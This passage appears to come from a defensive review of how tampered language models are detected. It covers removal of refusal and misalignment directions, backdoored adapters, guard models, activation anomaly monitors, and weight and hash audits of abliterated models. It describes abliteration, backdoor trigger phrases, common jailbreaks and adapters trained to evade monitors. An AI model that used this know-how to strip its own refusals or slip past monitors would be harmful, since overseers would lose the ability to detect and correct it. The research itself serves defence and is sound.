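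| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped only modestly. Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering and brought Llama within one point of its original rate. The cleaned vectors kept 88 to 113 percent of their intended effect, averaged over each model's tests. The method also worked on three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci left out of its training. In a test on one model and one trait, removing two, four or eight directions gave a worse balance between safety and usefulness than removing one.

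This is the best evidence that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part. But the separation is delicate. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in a test on Llama, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by about 50 percentage points. The method also takes more work than a single subtraction, because the optimizer needs training prompts and computing time. And the vectors in this study were made without malicious intent, so an attacker might still be able to mix the harmful and useful parts so thoroughly that no single direction separates them.

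### Finding the direction in a misaligned adapter

Refusal is the most studied target, but researchers have also tried to remove directions for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that a model learns from narrow fine-tuning. A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, may start recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to programming.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained insecure-code adapters for small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. Syed ran each model on 115 prompts with and without its adapter and took the difference between the average activations as the misalignment direction. Subtracting a multiple of this vector while the model ran made it misbehave less. This differs slightly from the projection formula because it subtracts a fixed amount whatever the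 activation is.

Misbehavior was measured as "code spillover", the number of answers that contained code or referred to insecure programming, though most of the prompts were unrelated to either. Subtraction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers out of 115, or 18 to 44 percentage points. In Llama it fell from 83 to 32, and in Gemma from 49 to 28. On 12 further prompts about topics such as deception and manipulation, the total across the four models fell from 24 answers out of 48 to 5. These reductions are large, but stray code is a symptom that can appear in harmless answers and be absent from harmful ones. The models were also small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

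Syed tested whether the particular direction mattered by replacing it with others of the same length, including random directions, directions at right angles to it, and directions from the wrong layer. None of the substitutes achieved even half the reduction in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, but a random direction sometimes did in Gemma. These controls are necessary because weakening an adapter in almost any way can appear to repair the model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that a projection in the style of a defense called Safe LoRA restored refusal, but so did shrinking the adapter's changes by the same amount.

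To test whether the direction reflects insecure code or just fine-tuning in general, Syed trained a Qwen adapter in the same way on secure code. The insecure-code direction had distinguished activations with the adapter from those without it 99.6 percent of the time, while the secure-code direction did so 50.0 percent of the time, which is chance. This supports a link between the direction and the content of the training data. However, the measured effect in this control was exactly zero, which is surprising because nearly any fine-tuning shifts activations at least a little, so the control is worth repeating.

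A defender using this method can take the direction from the suspect adapter itself. Directions from elsewhere are less reliable. Syed translated directions from one model family to another and reduced code spillover in 6 of 12 pairings, but in each of those six, at least one substitute direction worked about as well.

Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned, even when that direction comes from another copy of the same model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on bad medical advice, after which 4.48 percent of its answers were misaligned. Removing the direction computed from that model reduced the figure to 1.30 percent, but removing one computed from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 percent. A stored list of directions is therefore a poor form of this defense for emergent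 misalignment, and finding the direction in each suspect file looks more promising.

Some harmful directions may exist before any attack. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for them in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with no misaligned training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small subspace for each of four topics, and these subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

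Nadaf then tested whether this subspace was a cause of the misalignment. Narrow fine-tuning normally made 27.7 percent of the model's answers broadly misaligned, but none were when Nadaf projected the subspace out of the activations throughout training. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the original subspace to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

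This is unusually strong causal evidence, although it comes from one model. But the defender has to control the training, so the method suits companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers. The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so those customers would lose that behavior too. When Nadaf edited the weights after training instead, the misalignment remained.

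### Steering backdoored adapters toward refusal

LoRA-Patch, the defense by Huo and colleagues, is closely related to direction removal. It adds a refusal direction instead of removing one, but the defender estimates the direction in the same way. Huo and colleagues found that a backdoored adapter shifted a model's refusal direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. The defender can measure this shift without knowing the trigger.

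The patch changes the activation h in each of the last eight layers while the model runs:

h' = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the trusted base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b. Both have length 1. The first term pushes the model toward refusal as the base model represents it, and the second adjusts that push for the adapter.

Huo and colleagues tested the patch against five backdoors on each of three models. It reduced average attack success from 77 to 39 percent on Llama-3-8B, from 74 to 40 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78 to 50 percent on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by about two points or less on average in the Llama models and slightly more in Mistral. Three other defenses, including further training on clean examples, left attack success on Llama-3-8B between 75 and 80 percent. The patch was less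 effective on Mistral with adapters for a set of common-sense questions, where it reduced average attack success only from 79 to 71 percent. Steering the early or middle layers reduced mathematics accuracy to zero.

Speed is another advantage. Building a patch took about 15 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for further training and 83 for CROW, a defense that retrains the adapter to make its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. Subtraction can be even faster. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* reports a projection that cut a backdoor's success rate from 60.4 percent to zero in under five seconds, although the paper distinguishes this from erasing the backdoor. At these speeds, a hub or hosting company could treat every adapter it receives.

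Huo and colleagues also trained adapters to resist their own defense, by adding a penalty to the attacker's training whenever the adapter's refusal direction drifted from the base model's. The penalty shrank the patch's relative reduction in attack success from 55.6 percent to 21.5 percent. The patched model did what the attacker wanted on about 62 percent of triggered prompts, up from 35 percent without the penalty. The attacker lost little by adding it, since before patching the new backdoors worked about as often as the old ones and the adapters solved about as many mathematics problems.

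This attacker did much better than the one who had to keep a steering vector away from the refusal direction, most likely because an adapter offers more freedom. A steering vector shifts the model's activations in the same way on every prompt, so a vector that leaves refusal alone on one prompt will probably leave it alone on others. An adapter can change the model's behavior differently on different prompts. Huo and colleagues measured the refusal direction on prompts without the trigger. A backdoored adapter can keep the direction in place on those prompts and still make the model misbehave when the trigger appears. For adapters of this kind, drift in the refusal direction is more a superficial sign of tampering than a cause of the misbehavior.

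## The case for monitoring what the model does

Huo and colleagues showed that an attacker can keep an adapter's refusal direction mostly in place and still make the model misbehave. But the misbehavior is the purpose of the tampering, so the attacker can't give it up. Someone who strips a model's refusals wants it to answer harmful questions, and those answers have to appear in its output. A defender who judges the output doesn't need to know whether the attacker edited the weights, trained an adapter, poisoned a steering vector or used a method nobody has described yet.

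Monitoring matters most for abliteration, which adds no harmful direction that a defender could remove. It also covers accidents, such as when fine-tuning for a harmless purpose weakens refusals.

The term "monitoring" covers several different methods. A test battery is a set of prompts that the defender runs before deploying a model. A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that classifies prompts and responses during use. An anomaly monitor learns how the model's activations normally change from layer to layer and flags prompts that disturb the pattern. It is behavioral only in a loose sense, since it reads the same internal state that direction removal edits. Like the system-call monitor of Forrest and colleagues, it needs examples of normal operation but no list of known attacks.

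### Testing an adapter before use

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests whether a defender can find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The adapters turned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, text that tries to override a model's instructions. The filter labels each prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. To create the backdoor, Lelle added training examples of injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, and were labeled BENIGN. With 25 such examples, about 4 percent of the training data, the filter labeled every injection in the test set BENIGN when the phrase was present. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96 percent.

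To look for a backdoor, the defender puts a candidate phrase in front of each of 60 known injections and counts how many the filter now labels BENIGN. That share is the phrase's attack rate. The defender repeats this for 21 phrases and computes two statistics:

mean attack rate = average attack rate over all phrases

outlier gap = highest attack rate − mean attack rate

A clean adapter had a highest attack rate of 0.02 and a mean close to zero, so the gap between them was 0.02. An adapter with 20 poisoned examples reached 0.53 on its best phrase but averaged only 0.09, a gap of 0.44. This large outlier gap clearly indicates a narrow backdoor. With 50 poisoned examples, the mean rose to 0.32 because many phrases triggered the attack.

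They worked because the model had learned to respond to the letters "RFC" rather than to the exact phrase. In that last adapter, references to other RFC documents succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with only 17 percent for similar references to other technical standards. A defender therefore has to guess something close to the trigger, but not the exact trigger.

Lelle measured this closeness on 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 poisoned. The last column shows how many poisoned adapters each statistic detected at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones.

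| Phrases in the test | AUROC, outlier gap | AUROC, mean attack rate | Poisoned adapters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either |
| Trigger removed, other RFC references kept | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either |
| All RFC references removed | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 with the gap, 26 with the mean |

Every adapter the test missed was trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. In that range, the trigger worked 31 to 56 percent of the time on average, so the test missed only some of the weak backdoors.

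Lelle also built a detector that inspects the adapter's weights without running the model. It measures the variation in the size of the weight changes across the adapter's 196 components. On the same 34 adapters, it had an AUROC of 1.000 and caught all the adapters that the behavioral test had missed. But on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.65. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation among clean adapters in the small model, but by only about a quarter of that variation in the larger one, where the random seed used in training had a greater effect than the poisoning.

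The behavioral threshold, an outlier gap of 0.025, worked on the larger model without adjustment. It passed the one clean adapter in that test and flagged all six poisoned ones. It also correctly classified four adapters for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. This makes sense because a flipped label means the same thing in any model, while the normal size of a weight change depends on the model and how it was trained. The comparison with the weight detector isn't quite even, however. The weight detector was tested on 23 adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the behavioral test was run on seven, and its battery still included phrases close to the trigger.

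The Llama result also involved some luck. Two of the three Llama adapters, all trained on the same poisoned data, learned to respond mainly to "per", the first word of the trigger. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as a meaningless control, set off those two backdoors 85 to 90 percent of the time. The test caught both easily because many phrases in the battery began with "per".

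A different trigger removed this advantage. Lelle trained new Qwen adapters on the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which has no single rare word that the model could learn as the trigger. The backdoor worked 79 percent of the time on average but responded to almost nothing except close variants of the phrase. When Lelle took those variants out of the battery, the outlier gap no longer separated the three poisoned adapters (0.019, 0.025 and 0.031) from a clean one (0.029). The mean attack rate did somewhat better, with two poisoned adapters above its threshold of 0.008 and one right at it.

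The same experiment casts doubt on the claim of zero false alarms. With the full battery, the clean adapter's gap was 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold. On 60 prompts, a gap of 0.025 amounts to one or two changed labels, and Lelle set the threshold using only four clean adapters. The test also relies on having one obviously wrong answer, BENIGN. For a chatbot, the defender would first have to decide which outputs count as misbehavior.

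A defender can also try to recover the trigger from the model instead of guessing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it memorized in training. The scanner then looks for phrases that recur in those examples and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of the 13 clean models. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

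### Guard models

A guard model checks real users' prompts and the main model's responses, so it can catch misbehavior that a test battery did not trigger in advance. Guard models usually label a response safe or unsafe after it is finished, but a streaming guard scores it while the main model is still writing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version that classifies the user's prompt and then each token of the answer, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

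*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) presents an open English guard model with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough to run beside a much larger model. After each token, the guard estimates the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It stops the response if one estimate reaches 0.975 or if two in a row reach 0.70. The high threshold catches short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that gradually become harmful. When the guard monitors 64 responses at once on a data-center GPU, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response, or about a fifth of a second for a 500-token answer.

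Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their guard could do well in training by judging the question and ignoring the answer, because nearly all the harmful responses in its training data were harmful from the first token. When they tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it classified only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. This flaw matters for tampered models. Given the same harmful question, an intact model refuses while an abliterated one complies, so a guard that looks only at the question can't tell them apart.

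To fix this, they trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more responses, with safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, and averaged its weights with the original's. False alarms fell by 38 percent. The original training data also included harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, which are probably close to what an abliterated model would write.

Researchers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines missed harmful responses and false alarms:

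F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

WildGuardTest contains 1,689 responses, about 282 of them harmful. The guard missed about 85 of the harmful responses (30.1 percent) and flagged about 69 of the harmless ones (4.9 percent). Its F1 of 71.9 percent was its worst result. Its average F1 over six English benchmarks was 83.6 percent, up from 72.8 before the correction. Lenin and colleagues had chosen the stopping thresholds on the same benchmarks, but when they chose them on one half and tested on the other, the average was still 83.3.

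Other current guards have similar scores. Lenin and colleagues list an average of 83.6 for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard that read finished responses. *Exstill* (2026) measured the smaller version separately and got 83.7 on English responses and 89.9 on English prompts. A larger guard isn't necessarily better. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, got only 68.1 on responses in the same tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) scored fifteen guards in one run and found that Llama Guard 4 got 63 on a common set of responses, while a Nemotron guard a third of its size got 85.

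Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19.4 percent at least partly to wrong labels and 18.1 percent to disagreements about policy. A guard can also have a good F1 score and still flag many harmless requests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives WildGuard, an older guard, one of the best overall scores in its comparison, 84.8, but it misclassified 23 percent of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Guards may also do worse on material unlike their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2 percent drop in performance on newly written prompts.

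These figures are good enough to make a guard useful against a model that has lost its refusals. Even a guard with a 30 percent miss rate will soon flag a user who keeps asking such a model for harmful help, and a hosting company can then investigate the account or the model.

Guards are less suited to tampering whose output looks harmless. Lelle's backdoored filter gives a one-word answer, BENIGN, that no content classifier would flag. A steering vector that makes a model favor one brand produces polite and lawful text. *Shieldstral* (2026), a guard with 3 billion parameters, partly addresses this by letting the operator write the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The guard then compares its scores for "yes" and "no". Its F1 was 91.3 on a test of narrowly defined categories. An operator could ask whether a response pushes a particular product, but would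 have to suspect that problem first.

### Watching how activations change

An anomaly monitor can flag a backdoor even when its output looks harmless, because the monitor checks for signs that something has redirected the model. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, present a monitor that needs no clean copy of the model and no examples of attacks. They expected the layers' updates to the residual stream to follow a regular pattern on ordinary prompts, and a trigger to disturb that pattern at some layer as it steers the model toward the attacker's answer.

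The defender first runs the model on 200 clean prompts. For each prompt and layer, the defender records the update δ at the last token, just before the model starts to answer. This gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the update. The score for a layer on a new prompt is then

s = length of (δ − μ)/σ

where the subtraction and division apply to each number separately. Suppose an update has two numbers with means (2, 0) and standard deviations (1, 0.1). A new update of (3, 0.5) becomes (1, 5), which has a length of about 5.1. The second number moved less than the first, but it contributes far more to the score because it hardly varies on clean prompts.

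Some layers have larger scores than others, so the defender rescales each layer's score by its own mean and standard deviation on the clean prompts. The result is a list z with one entry per layer, and a single distance summarizes it:

D = √(zᵀPz)

P is the inverse of a matrix that records how the layers' scores vary together. With P, several slightly unusual scores can add up to a high distance when their combination is rare on clean prompts. A direct estimate of the matrix from only 200 examples would be unreliable, so Min and colleagues use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction.

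To set the alarm threshold, each clean prompt is left out in turn, the matrix is re-estimated from the others, and the left-out prompt's distance is computed. The threshold is the value that 10 percent of these distances exceed. In use, if a prompt's distance is above the threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message before the model has written anything, so the user never sees the harmful answer.

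Min and colleagues trained adapters with seven kinds of trigger and two kinds of misbehavior: refusing requests and answering with negative sentiment. A guard looking for dangerous content would probably miss both. They also tested the monitor on three types of jailbreak against clean models. DAN prompts tell the model to play an AI without rules, GCG adds a string of optimized gibberish to the prompt, and the role-play prompts are a milder version of DAN.

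| Model | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked | Clean prompts blocked | DAN flagged | GCG flagged | Role-play flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4 | 12.4 | 92 | 65.5 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 15.2 | 100 | 84.5 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8 | 15.6 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Without the monitor, the backdoors worked on an average of at least 97 percent of triggered prompts in every model. With the monitor, one backdoor accounts for much of the remaining success in Llama and most of it in Qwen2.5-14B, where it still worked about 77 percent of the time. That backdoor had made both models misbehave on clean prompts too, so the triggered prompts did not stand out. Min and colleagues leave it out of their headline average success rates, which are 4.2 percent for Llama and 1.3 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Defenders can't exclude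 such backdoors, but one that causes misbehavior without its trigger is easier to find by ordinary testing.

Attempts to repair the models sometimes did much worse. On Qwen2.5-7B, further training on clean examples left the backdoors working 99.7 percent of the time, and CROW left them working 74.3 percent of the time. CleanGen, which compares each token with the predictions of a trusted model, reduced the figure to 3.7 percent, but the defender must keep that second model in memory.

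The monitor also detected every prompt injection that asked for a different task in plain text, in both emails and coding questions. It detected malicious code hidden in emails just as reliably. When the malicious code was in a coding question, where code is normal, detection ranged from 43 percent on Llama to 100 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. For these tests, the clean examples had to come from the same kind of task, because a general set of instructions did not work. The monitor responds to what is unusual, whether or not it is harmful, and on Llama it flagged only 27 percent of harmful requests that had no jailbreak attached.

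The monitor probably works better against backdoors than against abliteration. The defender calibrates it on whatever model is in use, and an abliterated model complies with harmful requests as part of its normal operation, so the monitor may not flag that compliance. Min and colleagues did not test abliterated models.

The monitor adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. Speed stayed within 0.1 percent of normal on the two models timed. LLMScan, a detector trained on labeled jailbreaks, was more accurate but took between about 5 and 25 seconds per prompt. The defender needs access to the activations, which in practice means running the model.

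False alarms are the larger problem. Their rate exceeded the 10 percent target in most tests and reached 22 percent in the jailbreak tests on Qwen2.5-14B. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, then among 100,000 prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor would stop about 99 of the 100 attacks but also block about 15,000 harmless prompts. Few companies would accept that many false alarms. A company could raise the threshold and miss more attacks, or use the monitor only to choose which prompts get a slower check.

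Min and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade their monitor by adding its distance score to the training penalty. With a mild penalty, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor triggered by a single word worked 16.5 percent of the time, the one triggered by a contextual phrase 4 percent, and the one triggered by an instruction 76.5 percent. A version of the monitor that watched only one layer missed at least 90 percent of triggered prompts for all three backdoors. Watching every layer makes evasion harder, but an attacker needs only one trigger that works and can try several in private before uploading the adapter.

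## The case for checking the model file before it runs

People who upload a modified model usually name the model they started from. If a defender can get that original from a trusted source, they can compare the two before letting anyone use the modified version. Like a software allowlist, this check starts from something the defender trusts, so it doesn't require a list of harmful directions or depend on seeing harmful behavior during monitoring.

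Checking the model file works better for some kinds of tampering than others. A defender can compare an abliterated or fine-tuned model with the original. An adapter is a set of changes to its base model, so the defender already has the difference. Artifact audits help little with steering vectors, because there is no original to compare them with.

### What a hash can prove

The simplest check, comparing a downloaded file's hash with the one its publisher lists, is enough to catch crude substitutions. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes impostor files on Hugging Face. People who thought they were running Alibaba's Qwen2 were mining cryptocurrency for someone else, and one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

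Hashes also help catch honest mistakes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied how the model Pythia-2.8B developed, using copies saved at different stages of training, and required every copy to have a different hash. One widely used release failed this check because files with different labels contained identical weights.

The hash has to cover more than the weights. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared Google and Alibaba models with abliterated versions from a single uploader. The researchers hashed the weights, the settings and the chat template, which is the text pattern that wraps a user's message before the model reads it. The abliterated Gemma model had a different template as well as different weights. Because the template might have caused the differences they saw, the researchers threw out their results for that model and repeated the tests with the original template. Schulz,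 Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, also warn that a checksum of the weights misses changes elsewhere in a model file. They recommend signing the whole file and keeping a public registry of hashes for verified releases.

But a hash can't show how two files differ. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, points out that hashes stop matching after harmless operations such as converting a file to another format or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely to save memory). Fine-tuning also changes the hash. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. None of their hashes would match the original's, whether the uploader had taught the model chemistry or removed its refusals. A hub that rejected them all would lose many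 of the models its users want, so it needs an audit that identifies what kind of change someone made.

### Reading the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, starts by subtracting the base model's weights from the modified model's. For each weight matrix, this gives a matrix of changes, ΔW. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple pieces:

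ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. The more an activation points along v, the more the modified model writes along u. The vectors in the strongest pieces are called the top singular vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan found that these often correspond to behaviors the model learned in fine-tuning. They take the top 20 output directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream.

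The defender reads the directions out of the suspect file, so this check, unlike a blocklist, doesn't require anyone to have seen the attack before.

While the model runs, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. It flags any prompt whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, and the defender can then project that direction out of the activations with the formula used for direction removal. False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more prompts. The newest of n ordinary prompts has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for one direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions, so after a million ordinary prompts that chance is at most about 0.26 percent.

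Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. WeightWatch flagged at least 93 percent of the triggered conversations in eight of the nine, with a false positive rate below 1 percent in all nine. In the ninth, it flagged 67 percent, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary prompts used to set the normal range. Detection was much better with a different set of trigger words.

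Access to the weights greatly improved detection. On five models that attackers had poisoned through human-feedback training, WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7 percent of triggered prompts with under 2 percent false positives. BEAT, a detector that doesn't use the model's internals, flagged between 0.3 and 32 percent at a similar false positive rate.

WeightWatch can also help a defender inspect a model before deployment. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and had GPT-5.1 summarize those that scored highest or lowest on each direction. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions had summaries that mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo and Llama. They then gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, and Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. The audit had therefore found a real habit that no one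 had specified in advance. But it can find only behavior that occurs in the conversations, so it misses a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

The method is also less reliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to a model's weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others.

### Checking whether refusal is still there

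A weight difference shows that someone changed the model, but many changes leave its refusals alone. Messenger's scanner looks at the activations instead. It runs the model on 16 pairs of similar prompts that differ in whether they are harmful, such as how to hack into someone's bank account and how to set up one's own. It computes a difference-in-means direction, measures how far each activation lies along it, and then calculates

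separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within each group. If the harmful prompts average 10, the harmless ones average 2 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. When there is no original model to compare against, the scanner passes a model if its separation is above 3.5. When there is an original, the scanner also requires the two models' directions to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and their separations to differ by less than 20 percent.

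Messenger ran the scanner on 14 models and gave each one 20 harmful requests. These four had lost most of their refusals in different ways. For comparison, the original Llama 3.1 had a separation of 5.67 and the original Gemma 2 had 4.66.

| Model | What someone did to it | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3) | trained it on data without refusals | 1.32 | 95% |
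| Abliterated Llama 3.1 | standard abliteration | 3.33 | 93% |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 | a modified form of abliteration | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol (Llama 3.1) | fine-tuning, details unpublished | 5.45 | 97% |

The scanner flags Dolphin and the abliterated Llama but not the other two models. In DarkIdol, both the separation and the direction survived, so having the original model for comparison doesn't help. Messenger suspects that fine-tuning changed how the model turns its internal state into words, and considers this kind of tampering undetectable from middle-layer activations.

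Messenger counts the abliterated Gemma as a success for the comparison with an original, but the result is borderline. At the layer where the original's separation is highest, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15 percent, so the model was within both limits. The similarity fell to 0.70 at some other layers, so whether the scanner catches this model depends on which layers it checks.

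Messenger classified each of the 14 models using thresholds recomputed without it, and the scanner was right about 10, or 71 percent. One of the four errors arguably came from a wrong label. A Mistral model presented as an ordinary assistant had a separation of only 1.39 and answered 95 percent of the harmful requests. The scores are also imprecise because they are based on only 16 pairs of prompts. The typical 95 percent confidence interval was 3.4 wide, almost as large as the passing score.

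The scanner still works after changes that would make a hash check fail. For example, storing one Llama model's weights as 4-bit numbers changed its separation by at most 4.4 percent. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-center GPU.

### Combining weights and activations

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, uses both kinds of evidence. The audit needs a candidate model and a trusted reference, normally the original. It estimates a refusal direction r at each of the reference's middle layers, then measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along r in each model:

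gap = average over the middle layers of (mean on harmful prompts − mean on harmless prompts)·r

ρ = candidate's gap / reference's gap

If the reference has a gap of 8 and the candidate has a gap of 2, ρ is 0.25. An intact model has a ρ near 1, and abliteration pushes ρ toward 0. Dividing by the reference's gap puts models of different sizes on the same scale.

The second signal comes from WeightWatch. The rank-1 energy is the share of a weight change that lies in its strongest piece:

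E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 9/11, or 0.82, while four equal strengths give 0.25. Hurtado averages this ratio across the middle layers, over the same two kinds of matrix that WeightWatch uses.

Standard abliteration gets the highest possible score, E₁ = 1, because it replaces a matrix W with W − r(rᵀW). The change is the column r times the row rᵀW, and such a product has only one nonzero strength. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to spread its changes over many pieces, but not always, and *Cleave* (2026) notes that checks on single matrices can't distinguish the malicious removal of safeguards from harmless low-rank fine-tuning. E₁ also doesn't distinguish removing refusals from adding them. When Hurtado applied a method that restores refusals to an abliterated model, the model refused again and E₁ was still 1.0.

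The audit puts both signals on a common scale and adds them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average for a set of comparison models. The minus sign makes a small gap count as suspicious.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models that had lost their refusals and 37 with harmless edits, from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For the last three columns of the table, Hurtado set the threshold using all but one family and tested it on the family left out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tampered models caught and the share of harmless ones passed.

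| Method | AUROC, all models | Caught in unseen families | False positives in unseen families | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Rank-1 energy E₁ | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Messenger's scanner with a reference | 0.66 | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |

With one threshold for all the models, the combined audit caught 53 of the 57 tampered models (93 percent) and flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones (14 percent). Those five included two of the test's nine merges, which blend the weights of several models, so the audit flagged merges at a higher rate than ordinary fine-tunes. The error rates are rough because the test had so few models. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false positive rate in unseen families runs from 3 to 22 percent.

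The signals complement each other because the gap measures separation along only one direction, r. The tool Heretic can remove refusal along several directions at once. Its edit lies only partly along r, so harmful and harmless prompts can stay well separated along r even after the model has stopped refusing. The weight change still consists of a few strong components, so E₁ stays high. Hurtado found a similar problem with the gap in models trained to reason at length before answering. That reasoning may determine whether they refuse, and it happens after the point where the audit measures their activations.

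Hurtado also tried removing a direction at right angles to r. The gap barely changed (ρ was about 0.99), although E₁ was 1.0. This confirms that the gap can miss an edit, but this edit did no harm because the model kept refusing. How much harm an attacker can do this way depends on how many directions carry refusal.

These results also rely on behavioral monitoring, because Hurtado used a guard model to determine which models had lost their refusals. A second guard model from a different family gave the same result for 55 of the 59 models it checked. A tampered model that behaves well in the guard model's test would count as intact.

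### Why the reference has to be genuine

Anyone who can supply a false reference can defeat Hurtado's audit without any training. An owner who trains a model specifically to pass the audit can also defeat it, even when the reference is genuine.

Choosing the wrong reference model by mistake matters less. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the wrong original, the version from before chat training. E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the model.

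Hurtado recommends guarding against dishonest uploaders with an attested reference, an original model whose identity someone trustworthy has vouched for. The publisher could sign the original's hash, or secure hardware could record how the developer trained the model. A platform would refuse any reference that an uploader supplied without such proof. The exact hash can show that the defender is comparing a modified file with the right original, though it can't show whether the changes are harmful.

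### How many alarms are right

A hub that audited every upload would face the same problem as network anomaly detectors, which is that most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Axelsson illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it.

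The same calculation works for model files. Let p be the share of files that are tampered with, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

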